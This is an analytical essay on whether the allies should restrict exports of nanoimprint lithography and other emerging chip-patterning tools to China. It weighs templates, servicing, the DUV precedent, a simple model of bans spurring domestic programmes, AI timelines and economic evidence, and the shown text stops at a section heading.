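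The PL-AS is also a poor guide to China's progress on processors. It presses the whole wafer at once, which is faster than stamping field by field, but Prinano claims only that its alignment can reach below 100 nm, compared with Canon's average of about 2.4 nm. Photonic chips can tolerate looser alignment because many have only three or four patterned layers, while a processor has dozens. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) reports that Prinano does not intend to compete in advanced processors or AI chips.

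Other Chinese firms have chosen similarly forgiving products. Tianren Weina, in Qingdao, can build about 30 nanoimprint machines a year and has many customers in optics for augmented-reality glasses and in biochips. Even Huxiu, whose coverage of the Chinese industry is enthusiastic, reports that nobody there can predict when a template will wear out. Engineers find out by trial and error, and an early failure can disrupt the schedule for a whole batch. These businesses could still fund years of practice with templates and resist, some of which would carry over to chips that are harder to make.

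### The other candidates

Chipmakers already rely on electron-beam writers to make masks and templates, but the machines are too slow to pattern wafers directly in volume. A mask has sixteen times the area of the field it prints, so a machine that takes eight hours to write a mask might write one field on a wafer in half an hour. A hundred fields would take about two days, or longer if the finer detail slowed the machine down. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed up writing with thousands of parallel beams, but it went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its patents. In 2025, a team at Zhejiang University in China reportedly began trials of a very precise single-beam writer, which would be useful for research and prototypes.

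Substrate, the American X-ray start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $100 million and could print features comparable to those of ASML's most advanced machines. A laboratory print is weak evidence of how many defects a machine would produce or how fast it would run in a factory. Substrate also plans to make chips in its own American fabs instead of selling machines, so it would lose few sales if exports of the machine were banned. The risk would be that its designs or engineers reached China.

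xLight, the American accelerator firm, won a provisional promise of up to $150 million from the US Commerce Department in December 2025. It still has to build its prototype. Because its light source would feed ASML's scanners, restricting the source would add little while China cannot buy those scanners. It might matter more if Chinese engineers built a good scanner but could not make a bright enough light for it.

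Directed self-assembly remains an active research field. The programme for a 2025 conference on new patterning methods (SPIE, 2025) lists three sessions on it and two on nanoimprint. *Nanoimprint lithography performance and applications* (Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Canon's engineers on combining the two. If a stamp could form the guide pattern, self-assembly would not need an optical machine for that step. For China, though, the more immediate attraction would be using self-assembly with the DUV scanners it already owns. An export would then be some chemicals and a recipe, which are much easier to ship unnoticed than a lithography machine.

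### What an export would hand over

A Chinese fab that bought Canon's machine would also need templates, resist, knowledge of how to run the process, and regular servicing. China is shorter of some of these than of others.

#### The machine

Chinese firms can already build a press, but they have not shown that they can match Canon's overlay or keep particles out as well. They can learn the principles from Canon, which explains on its website how it measures misalignment through the template, reshapes the wafer with laser heat, and uses filters and air curtains to keep particles away. Its engineers have also published technical papers, such as *Nanoimprint lithography methods for achieving sub-3nm overlay* (Yamamoto, Wada and colleagues, 2021). Patents add more detail because they have to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

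Publications help less with the many small faults that engineers find only by running a machine. Resnick charts particle counts on nine machines between 2016 and 2023, as Canon worked towards its target. A Chinese rival could read about the air curtains and still need years to match Canon's results. It could probably skip some of that work if it had a Canon machine to take apart and measure, which is the best argument for withholding even a single machine.

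Prinano has made some progress alone. The Chinese electronics site EEFocus reports that the company developed its own systems for controlling the template's shape and the pattern of resist droplets.

#### Templates and resist

Templates look like the most useful thing to withhold, because a fab keeps needing more of them. One imprint unit running nonstop would process about 220,000 wafers a year and use up about 110 templates at Canon's figure for template life, or 4,400 at SemiAnalysis's. A ban on templates could therefore disable machines that China had already bought.

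The templates are also hard to make. DNP has worked on them since 2003, and *Development status of nanoimprint templates for advanced semiconductor devices* (Nagai, 2025) still reports efforts to meet the resolution and defect standards for advanced chips. Making the master template requires one of the best electron-beam mask writers. Even Canon's partners have trouble inspecting templates, because electron-beam inspection is too slow and optical inspection isn't sharp enough.

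A Chinese fab with a good master template and a machine for copying it could get around a template ban. Canon makes such a machine, the FPA-1100NR2, with a target of four copies an hour, far more than a single imprint unit would use even if each template lasted only 50 wafers. So a control that stopped finished templates but let through the copying machine and the mask writer would probably fail. Chinese chipmakers also have a reason to make their own templates, because each one carries part of a particular chip's design, and a company like Huawei is unlikely to want to send its circuit layouts to a Japanese printing company.

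China seems less dependent on foreign resist. Prinano has developed its own, and says it used customised materials for the Litra wafers. It is unclear whether these materials would work as well as foreign ones on the finest patterns, but banning Japanese resist alone probably wouldn't stop Chinese nanoimprint.

#### Know-how

A fab has to learn where to put the droplets for each circuit, how to etch through the hardened resist, and when to replace the template. Some of this is specific to the chip. For instance, Iwaki found that Micron could reduce certain defects by adding features to the circuit layout. Canon has software that tests droplet recipes in simulation, and it would presumably provide customers with some of this help when they buy the machine.

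Kioxia and Micron have years of results from testing nanoimprint for memory chips, which a Chinese competitor would find valuable. But for leading-edge processors, nobody has a working nanoimprint process to hand over, so a control imposed now would mainly deny Chinese engineers the equipment to develop one.

Much of the basic knowledge left the West long ago through ordinary academic work, and no export control could take it back. Nanjing University's *Ge Haixiong* (2020) describes a nanoimprint professor there who was a post-doctoral researcher at Princeton from 2001 to 2003. At Princeton, Ge worked with Stephen Chou, who invented the technique in the 1990s.

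#### Servicing

Servicing gives the supplier leverage after a sale. Canon's engineers know how to keep the machine aligned and clean, and a customer without them would have to find spare parts and diagnose faults alone. Chinese toolmakers could help with some of this, but they have little experience with a machine this accurate.

This matters because buyers can transfer machines to other companies. SemiAnalysis says Japan's controls do not prohibit re-export, so a company that legally bought a Canon machine could pass it on to an advanced Chinese fab. If Canon then refused to service the machine and DNP refused to supply templates for it, the new owner might struggle to produce chips with it, but Chinese engineers could still study it.

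## Why restrict a tool before it works?

Supporters of early controls argue that governments tend to restrict chipmaking tools only after China has bought plenty of them. Their main example is immersion DUV lithography.

### The late restrictions on DUV machines

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told the US Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that Chinese firms bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022. The United States tightened its own rules in October 2022, but it needed the Netherlands to act too.

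American, Dutch and Japanese officials reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Dutch curbs on the better immersion models took effect that September, but the government let ASML keep shipping them to China until the end of the year, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China*, 2023). The Dutch government withdrew part of that permission before the year ended. Bloomberg attributed the change to American pressure, according to Dutch News (*ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, 2024).

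Chinese buyers then turned to the NXT:1980i, an older model that can also make 7 nm chips but that the allies withheld only from certain advanced fabs. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that Chinese orders for this model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, when China bought about 90 of them. When the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1980i in September 2024, ASML expected no effect on its finances.

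Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the machines China bought in 2024 could pattern several million 7 nm wafers a year. Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026, which would take about 130,000 wafers if each holds about 60 dies and only a fifth of them work. The capacity estimate is an upper limit, since it assumes that the machines run nonstop and make nothing else. But it suggests that China already owns enough machines for Huawei's plans, and that low yields and a shortage of memory chips are now bigger obstacles.

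Supporters of early controls contrast this with EUV. Ball noted that few people outside the chip industry had heard of the machines when the Dutch blocked sales to China in 2019. No Chinese fab owned one at the time. McGuire says the leading chipmakers were two generations ahead of China in 2019 and are now three ahead, and gives much of the credit to export controls on equipment.

The DUV case is good evidence for acting quickly once a machine works. It is weaker evidence for acting earlier, because immersion DUV was an established product that Chinese fabs also used to make ordinary chips. The argument for restricting nanoimprint today depends on five general premises.

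### "A delivered tool cannot be recalled"

No new ban could retrieve the immersion machines that Chinese fabs already run. They have about 350, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years of lithography experience.

But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that these machines need maintenance from their maker about every six months, and that withdrawing it would seriously degrade China's fleet within a year. If so, the allies could wait to see whether a tool works, and withdraw maintenance later if it does.

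American companies stopped servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs after the October 2022 rules, but those fabs kept running and even expanded. McGuire thinks continued Dutch and Japanese sales and servicing helped them do so. This was therefore only a partial test, and nobody knows what would happen if every supplier withdrew at the same time.

Withdrawing service could also backfire. @lithos_graphein argues that it would leave Chinese toolmakers free to dismantle a fleet worth more than $25 billion and to collect operating data that ASML now keeps to itself. Chinese engineers would also keep what they had learned from a nanoimprint machine if its service and templates were cut off. The premise therefore holds better for knowledge than for production.

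### "Early customers help to make a tool work"

Toolmakers improve their machines partly by seeing how they perform in fabs. @lithos_graphein says data from working scanners is central to how ASML develops new ones. That is one anonymous insider's account, but it fits Canon's years of trials with memory makers.

If a Chinese fab tested Canon's nanoimprint machine, Canon would learn of faults it could fix, and the fab's engineers would learn how to run the machine. SMIC might be an unusually patient test customer because it has no EUV machines. A ban would prevent both kinds of learning.

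However, a Chinese fab that wanted nanoimprint and couldn't buy from Canon would probably turn to a domestic supplier such as Prinano, which would then get the feedback instead. An essay by @lithos_graphein uses this reasoning to oppose a complete ban on DUV sales, arguing that no local rival will break into the market if ASML can keep selling some immersion machines to China. The essay says that even Nikon can't get its immersion machines into advanced fabs, though they are as good as ASML's. The argument is less convincing for nanoimprint, because Canon has no established position in Chinese fabs to protect.

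### "A ban costs least while sales are few"

ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so a complete ban on immersion sales there would be expensive for the company. Canon has placed its nanoimprint machines mostly for trials, so a ban on them would cost it little current revenue.

Current revenue may be the wrong measure for a new product, though, because a ban also removes its future customers. ASML could replace some of its lost sales. The House committee quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, as saying that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere after a "temporary hiccup", because the world would still need the chips. Canon can't count on this, because a processor fab elsewhere can buy EUV machines. The Chinese firms that can't buy them may be the customers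 most willing to put up with nanoimprint's faults.

Losing those customers could leave Canon with less money to fix the faults. If the aim is only to protect the EUV chokepoint, that might count as a success, because China can't use a tool that never works. But memory makers in Japan and the United States would lose a potentially cheaper way to make chips.

### "Allies agree more easily before they depend on the trade"

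When the Dutch government stopped the EUV shipment, ASML had no established EUV business in China to lose. Agreement on DUV has been much harder to reach. McGuire says significant gaps remain between American and allied controls after years of negotiation. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching restrictions, after which the US Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their equipment. Stanciuc reports that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

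The ministry, however, complained mainly about American law reaching into other countries. An American rule covering Canon's Japanese factories could cause the same resentment in Tokyo even if Canon had no Chinese sales to lose. It may also be hard to convince an ally that a machine is dangerous before it can make a processor. But the Wassenaar countries agreed to control EUV masks and resists years before anyone used EUV to make commercial chips, so allies will sometimes restrict an immature technology, at least when the items are minor.

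### "Waiting for proof means acting too late"

The allies took most of 2023 to turn their informal agreement into a halt on the best immersion machines. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers increased production on the older ones far faster than American policymakers had expected, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. If officials wait to start talks until a memory maker uses nanoimprint in volume, Chinese firms could have a year or more to buy machines.

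Policymakers misjudged DUV, which is also a reason to doubt their forecasts about its rivals. They would have to guess which of nanoimprint, electron beams, X-rays and self-assembly will matter, and most of these may never be used to make processors. They could avoid guessing by restricting every candidate, but they would have to accept the drawbacks of several bans when perhaps only one would do any good.

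Patterning tools also mature slowly. EUV did, and Canon's long trials suggest nanoimprint will too. Officials may therefore have years of warning before a tool is ready, but China could learn a lot from a few machines in that time.

A ban could also alert China to a promising technology. Chinese planners can read the American control list, see which technologies American engineers take seriously, and fund those. The published thresholds give them a performance target. There is little direct evidence of this, and for nanoimprint the effect is probably small, because Canon advertises the technology itself. Prinano delivered its own machine eight months after the December 2024 rule, so it must have started work well before. Listing an obscure chemical recipe for self-assembly might have a larger effect, since it could draw attention to something few people had noticed.

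### A simple model

Some of these arguments imply that a ban lowers China's chance of success, while others imply that a ban raises it. A small model makes it easier to compare the two effects. The model covers one technology, such as nanoimprint, and success means that China uses it to make advanced chips in volume by a chosen date.

- *a* is the chance that China succeeds with imported tools.
- *b* is the chance that it succeeds through its own programme.
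- *s* is the proportional rise in *b* that a ban causes, which measures the spur effect. If *s* is 50%, a *b* of 10% becomes 15%.

Assume that the two routes are independent and that the ban stops all imports. Without a ban, China fails only if both routes fail, so its chance of success is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

With a ban, only the domestic route is left, and the chance is b(1 + s). The ban lowers China's chance of success only if:

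sb < a(1 − b)

The left-hand side is the extra chance of domestic success that the ban creates. The right-hand side is the chance that imports would have worked and the domestic programme would have failed, which is the only case in which withholding the tool makes a difference.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates:

| | a = 4%, b = 5% | a = 4%, b = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance without a ban | 8.8% | 23.2% |
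| With a ban and no spur effect | 5% | 20% |
| With a ban and s = 20% | 6% | 24% |
| With a ban and s = 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Break-even value of s | 76% | 16% |

If China's domestic programme has a 5% chance of success without a ban, the ban helps unless it raises that chance by more than 76%, to above 8.8%. If the chance is already 20%, an increase of more than 16%, to above 23.2%, makes the ban backfire. So a ban works best on a tool that China could import but would struggle to build.

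The gap between 76% and 16% looks so large partly because *s* is a proportion. In percentage points, the break-even increases in *b* are nearly the same, at 3.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A ban is much riskier against a strong programme if it multiplies the programme's existing chances, but the programme's strength hardly matters if the ban adds a fixed amount, such as one more funded laboratory.

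Both *b* and *s* are hard to estimate. China was trying to build lithography machines well before the current controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a 2015 roadmap under which Chinese firms were to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020. As for *s*, ASML expects tighter controls to speed up Chinese toolmakers, while CNAS and the House committee think Beijing's priorities would hardly change.

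#### Where the assumptions fail

The two routes are probably not independent. If nobody can stop templates from wearing out, both Canon's machine and a Chinese copy will fail. If imported tools could succeed only where Chinese ones would too, a ban would prevent nothing, and it would do harm if it spurred China to build its own.

The link could also favour the ban. Chinese engineers could study imported machines, so withholding them might reduce *b*, and *s* could be negative. CNAS makes a related argument about servicing: China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers, and those who have to repair old ASML machines cannot build new ones.

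Some machines may also reach China through intermediaries despite a ban. If the ban therefore cut *a* only from 4% to 2%, the break-even value of *s* in the first example would drop from 76% to about 39%.

#### Other costs

A ban can reduce China's chances and still not be worth its price. Let *V* be the harm to the allies if China succeeds, and *C* the other costs of the ban, including lost sales, friction with Japan and reduced research. The ban is worthwhile if:

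V × [a(1 − b) − sb] > C

In the first example, with *s* at 20%, the ban lowers China's chance of success by 2.8 percentage points. If China's success would do $100 billion of harm, the ban is worth up to $2.8 billion. The allies pay *C* in every case, but the ban changes the outcome in only a few cases out of a hundred. This helps explain why people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the policy.

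### Delay

The model allows only for success or failure, but many supporters of controls mainly want to slow China down. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. McGuire cites this as a break with the earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead.

Suppose China could make processors with imported nanoimprint machines by 2033, or with its own by 2038. If a ban spurs the domestic programme to succeed by 2036, the ban still delays China by three years. But if the imported machines would never have worked, the ban only helps China make processors two years sooner.

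Imports are usually the faster route, so a ban may reduce China's chances in the near term and increase them later. For another example with made-up numbers, let *s* be 50%. If *a* is 2% and *b* is 1% by 2032, the ban cuts China's chance of success by then from about 3% to 1.5%. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 20% by 2042, the ban raises the chance from 24% to 30%. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on which years matter most.

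### When very capable AI arrives

Many people in this debate focus on the years around the arrival of very capable AI, because a country's chip supply would then most affect its economic and military power. In early 2025 the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, described two scenarios in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, denying China chips could limit how much AI it can run at the crucial time. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have developed its own chipmaking by then, and the controls may have sped that up.

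Short AI timelines strengthen the case for restricting AI chips and the servicing of DUV machines, but weaken the case for restricting a patterning technology that is a decade away. If very capable AI arrives in 2028, a nanoimprint ban will make almost no difference, because no Chinese fab is likely to be making processors with the technology by then. Even after a fab gets a new tool working, installing the chips and training a model on them takes roughly one to two more years.

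If very capable AI takes until 2045, China may well have its own EUV machines by then and not need nanoimprint. So the ban is most valuable if such AI arrives after nanoimprint could have started producing processors but before Chinese EUV machines start producing them. That period might run from the early to the late 2030s, or might not exist if Chinese EUV comes first.

Any estimate of a ban's value has to account for this uncertainty. If there is a 30% chance that AI arrives in that period, and China's success matters only if it does, the $2.8 billion in the earlier example falls to $840 million.

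*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader version of the timing objection, arguing that policy on where chips are made comes too late if AI timelines are short, and that if they are long, countries will gain more from using AI well than from making the chips. A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that controls matter most between 2025 and 2035, because China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before then. The author later accepted that export controls on chips probably would matter. But even on the commenter's dates, nanoimprint would be relevant only towards the end of the period.

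Chips would also remain useful after very capable AI arrived. The same commenter pointed out that a country with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many AI agents, so closing a route that would have opened a few years later could still be worthwhile. But very capable AI might help Chinese engineers solve the template problem or finish their own EUV machine, which could make the delay from a ban much shorter than today's estimates of Chinese progress imply.

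## Do controls on chipmaking tools make China build its own?

American and allied export controls have probably led Chinese fabs to buy more Chinese equipment, mainly for steps such as etching. It is much less clear that they have helped China build lithography machines. Their effect on Chinese toolmaking is hard to measure because China was already spending heavily to replace foreign tools before the main controls began in October 2022.

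### How a ban could help Chinese toolmakers

A ban gives domestic toolmakers customers. Fabs lose money when a machine ruins wafers, so they prefer machines that have already worked in other fabs. A new toolmaker can't show that its machine works until a fab agrees to run it. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese fabs bought little domestic equipment before the controls, despite years of state support for it. Once foreign tools became unavailable, or looked as if they soon might be, the fabs had their own reason to buy Chinese tools.

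American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes how Chinese toolmakers gained from the controls in memory chips. The flash-memory maker YMTC lost access to American tools in 2022, and the DRAM maker CXMT lost it in January 2025. Naura and AMEC, two of China's leading makers of etching and other chip equipment, took over much of the business, and their engineers could then improve their machines on working production lines. YMTC now has a flash-memory line with only Chinese equipment, and its third fab will reportedly use only Chinese equipment too.

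The state can also add money. China's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, had about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). The third phase has $47 billion, though American Affairs says officials have been slow to spend it after earlier corruption scandals. In late 2025 the government launched another fund, for chips, AI and other "hard tech", which may raise up to $144 billion. It plans to invest over 15 to 20 years, which could suit a technology as immature as nanoimprint.

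Engineers who no longer install and tune foreign tools can work on domestic ones. Gregory Allen of CSIS cites a report that YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on removing American technology, in a campaign that began in 2019. But a ban can also leave engineers less time for domestic tools if they have to repair foreign machines without the maker's help.

YMTC began that campaign about three years before it lost its American tools. A year before the campaign began, the United States had stopped sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and YMTC feared it might be next. Fear of future controls can therefore spur a firm that is not itself under controls, so the effect is hard to attribute to a particular rule. This also suggests that a ban on nanoimprint would add little urgency, since Chinese chipmakers already expect to lose foreign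 tools.

### China's plans before the controls

Allen thinks critics overstate how much export controls push China to build its own tools. A Chinese government plan from 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap that set targets for older lithography machines also called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, the year before the main controls. China also came to dominate production of solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted.

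American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese fabs would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools because they had to compete with foreign fabs. It disputes the idea that China had always aggressively pursued self-reliance in chips.

These accounts are compatible. Officials had sought domestic tools for years, while fab managers wanted the best machines they could buy. The controls gave the managers a reason to support domestic tools, which could speed up the programme even if Beijing's goals never changed.

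### What Chinese fabs buy

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen sharply, but only after a delay:

| Equipment and period | Chinese-made share of purchases in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All types, before the controls | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| All types, 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by another estimate | Allen |
| All types, 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| All types, 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
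| Etching and thin-film deposition, latest figure | 40% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

The figures come from different counts, so the size of the jump after 2023 is uncertain. Part of the jump may also come from the end of stockpiling. Chinese fabs stockpiled foreign machines in 2023 and 2024, which lowered the domestic share, and the share would recover once they stopped even if Chinese toolmakers sold no more than before. For example, if fabs buy $5 billion of domestic equipment and $45 billion of foreign equipment, the domestic share is 10%. If foreign purchases then fall to $30 billion, the share rises to 14%. Foreign purchases would have to fall by about four-fifths for the share to reach 35% this way. They can't have fallen anywhere near that much, since ASML alone still earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, so Chinese toolmakers must have sold much more.

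Chinese toolmakers sold mostly simpler equipment, though. Shivakumar and colleagues think the gains probably reflect tools for older chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces in SMIC's 28 nm production. In lithography, a supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called local tools "still a blank spot", with most production lines using ASML or Nikon machines.

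Individual companies' results fit this pattern. By the end of 2024 AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers, and Naura has reported about 3,000, according to American Affairs. SMEE, the Shanghai lithography company, was supposed to finish its first 28 nm machine in late 2022, but SMIC did not receive it until the summer of 2025.

Research spending didn't obviously jump after the controls either. Allen added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast from 2015 onwards, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China keener on domestic tools but left its toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and advice. By 2022 China was already investing about as fast as its toolmakers could absorb, and the new controls cut off much of the foreign help. Allen also suggests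 that stockpiling foreign machines may have temporarily slowed demand for Chinese ones.

The budgets are an imperfect measure of research on chipmaking tools. About 18% of Naura's revenue comes from other businesses, such as battery and solar equipment, and its accounts don't report research spending on those separately. SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries are missing from the data because they don't publish such figures. They are among the companies most involved in lithography, so a surge in lithography research after the controls might not show up.

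#### The half-domestic rule

In late 2025 Chinese officials reportedly began telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production capacity should be Chinese. American Affairs says this guidance is unofficial, probably unwritten, and most likely from the industry ministry. Officials typically reject proposals below 50% but allow exceptions when suitable Chinese tools are scarce. They apply the guidance mainly to older types of chip and give fabs making advanced chips considerable leeway.

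The guidance guarantees Chinese toolmakers a market even without a new foreign ban. It probably helps lithography less. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei, so a fab could buy all its lithography machines abroad and still meet the target with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

### The dispute at CSIS

Researchers at the same think tank have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Shivakumar and colleagues attribute the shift towards domestic suppliers to the controls, though they acknowledge that comprehensive data don't exist. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, say American restrictions "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. They object mainly to controls that the United States imposes alone, which also help Japanese and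 European competitors. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an interest in looser controls, funded that work.

Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more. But he argues that wanting these tools is not enough, and that recent controls also made them harder to develop. Before October 2022, foreign firms could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. American firms no longer can, and US allies have added their own restrictions.

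Allen's market figures end in 2023, before the domestic share jumped, so they cannot show a delayed effect on purchasing. The newer figures make it harder to argue that the controls changed little, but they are weaker evidence of technical progress than they look. Shivakumar and colleagues say the 35% share beat a government target of 30%, while the roadmap Allen describes set its 30% target for equipment used at the 20–14 nm nodes. A fab making car chips can buy many Chinese furnaces without bringing China closer to that target.

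The controls have therefore probably sped up the adoption of tools that Chinese firms could already make, or nearly make. For nanoimprint, it matters more whether the controls help Chinese engineers invent tools that are harder to make.

### Studies with a comparison group

Several economists have tried to separate the effect of American controls from the effects of China's own policies. They compare firms or products that a control affected with similar unaffected ones, before and after the control took effect.

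#### Evidence for a spur

The strongest evidence comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials first proposed to cover 77 product categories, but dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

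The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to the second group's, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. The affected firms could not fully replace the lost US imports by buying elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, and the increase in applications lasted at least six years.

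Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also filed 361% more patents in the restricted technologies, an increase of about 0.07 patents per firm each year from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Some may have won their customers because of the controls, so the estimate could exaggerate the response of firms that were already suppliers before the rule.

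The results for patents are more robust than those for research spending, which were no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a very similar one. The comparison with goods that American officials dropped may also overstate the rule's effect. Officials dropped those goods partly because they mattered less to the military, and Beijing may have cared less about them too. If China was increasing its support for the more sensitive technologies anyway, Chinese policy would account for some of the apparent effect. Liu and colleagues checked for differences in state ownership, market concentration and trade, but none of these directly measures subsidies.

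#### Evidence against, and mixed results

The American Entity List seems to have reduced innovation at many of the firms on it. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that firms added between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9% fewer patents than comparable firms, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But Chinese firms in fields that supply ideas to the restricted fields filed modestly more patents, much as the suppliers did after the 2007 rule.

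These results suggest that losing American collaborators makes invention harder, while losing an American product creates an opening for anyone who can make a substitute. Controls on nanoimprint cover the technology as well as the machines, so they could have both effects.

Figures on research spending are also easy to misread. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised firms' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies, but had little or even negative effect on innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant increase in listed firms' research spending or research intensity, though their total assets fell. They suggest that shrinking assets may explain the higher intensity in earlier studies, which measured research spending as a share of assets. A 14% fall in assets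 would raise that share by about 16% even if research spending stayed the same.

Hayakawa and Yang also found that firms facing the strictest licensing rules received more government subsidies. This supports the idea that controls attract subsidies, though the subsidies didn't produce a clear increase in research.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) looks at patent applications in China by field. In the fields that American policy restricted, applications from the United States fell by 12–40% compared with other fields, while local Chinese applications did not decline significantly.

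#### What Chinese buyers did first

Chinese firms can respond to a ban by finding another supplier. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Securing Technological Leadership?* that Chinese firms on American restriction lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, while their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Affected American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed firms. A control on named buyers can therefore create demand for domestic substitutes among firms it does not cover.

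China at first responded to American controls on chipmaking equipment largely by buying from other countries. Using monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024, Bonnet and colleagues estimated that the controls raised equipment exports to China from the other main producing countries by 66.2%. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. They found no significant fall in American equipment exports. Some of the extra purchases were probably stockpiling, because Chinese fabs expected Dutch and Japanese controls to follow.

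The period after 2022 is therefore limited evidence about the effects of a complete ban. Chinese fabs lost access to some American tools but could still buy many foreign ones, so they had less reason to build their own than they would under a complete ban. If Japan refused to export Canon's nanoimprint machine, Chinese fabs would have few foreign alternatives, and a fab that still wanted a nanoimprint machine would have to turn to a Chinese company.

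Most of the firm-level evidence also predates the main controls on chipmaking tools. The study of the 2007 rule ends in 2013, Hayakawa and Yang's data end in 2022, and Cao and colleagues looked at firms listed by 2019. Bonnet and colleagues do cover the main controls, but they measure trade. They also say they cannot use their data on Chinese chip production to separate the effect of the controls from that of China's industrial policy.

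### China's EUV and electron-beam programmes

The EUV prototype in Shenzhen is the closest thing in lithography to a test of what happens when foreign suppliers sell China nothing. Huawei and an optics institute in Changchun lead the wider effort, according to American Affairs. Chinese teams are pursuing at least three ways of producing EUV light, and the most advanced resembles ASML's.

The prototype's builders reportedly included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. Some parts of a DUV scanner, such as the stages that move the wafer, the vibration damping and the control software, could help with an EUV machine, but the lenses could not. The team must also make all these parts work together for months at a time, and American Affairs describes this integration as ASML's real advantage.

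Industry observers quoted in American Affairs are more optimistic. They think a prototype was complete about two years earlier and that SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, has been building a full production process around it. On that timetable, China might make small numbers of advanced chips with EUV in 2027. Nobody has verified this, and American Affairs calls the scenario speculative. It is also unclear how much a stolen machine would speed up China's progress, a question Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) raise when discussing American suspicions that one reached China.

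The programme is weaker evidence that the ban spurred China than its size suggests. China's 2015 roadmap already called for domestic EUV machines before 2030, four years before the Dutch stopped the shipment. The government's reported target of 2028 and the insiders' estimate of 2030 are both close to that deadline. But SMIC was the customer for the blocked machine, and if ASML had delivered it, SMIC would have had much less reason to help develop a Chinese one. So the ban probably made the programme more serious, though it may not have moved the official deadline much.

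China has made less visible progress on electron-beam writers. The best machines for writing masks come from IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan. American Affairs finds no public sign that a Chinese company has a comparable, production-proven multi-beam writer. Nanoimprint requires the same kind of machine to make its master templates. China would probably have to rely on imported writers already in the country or get its masks made abroad.

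The control on electron-beam machines that pattern wafers directly may be the closest parallel to an early control on nanoimprint. The Wassenaar countries put these machines on their list in 2015, when no fab used them to make chips in volume. A decade of restrictions has not produced a visible Chinese industry, probably because hardly any fab wanted such a machine. The best-known Chinese one, a single-beam writer at Zhejiang University, is far too slow for mass production. If weak demand is the reason, the case supports the view that a ban helps toolmakers mainly when it sends them customers.

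### Do continued sales hold back local rivals?

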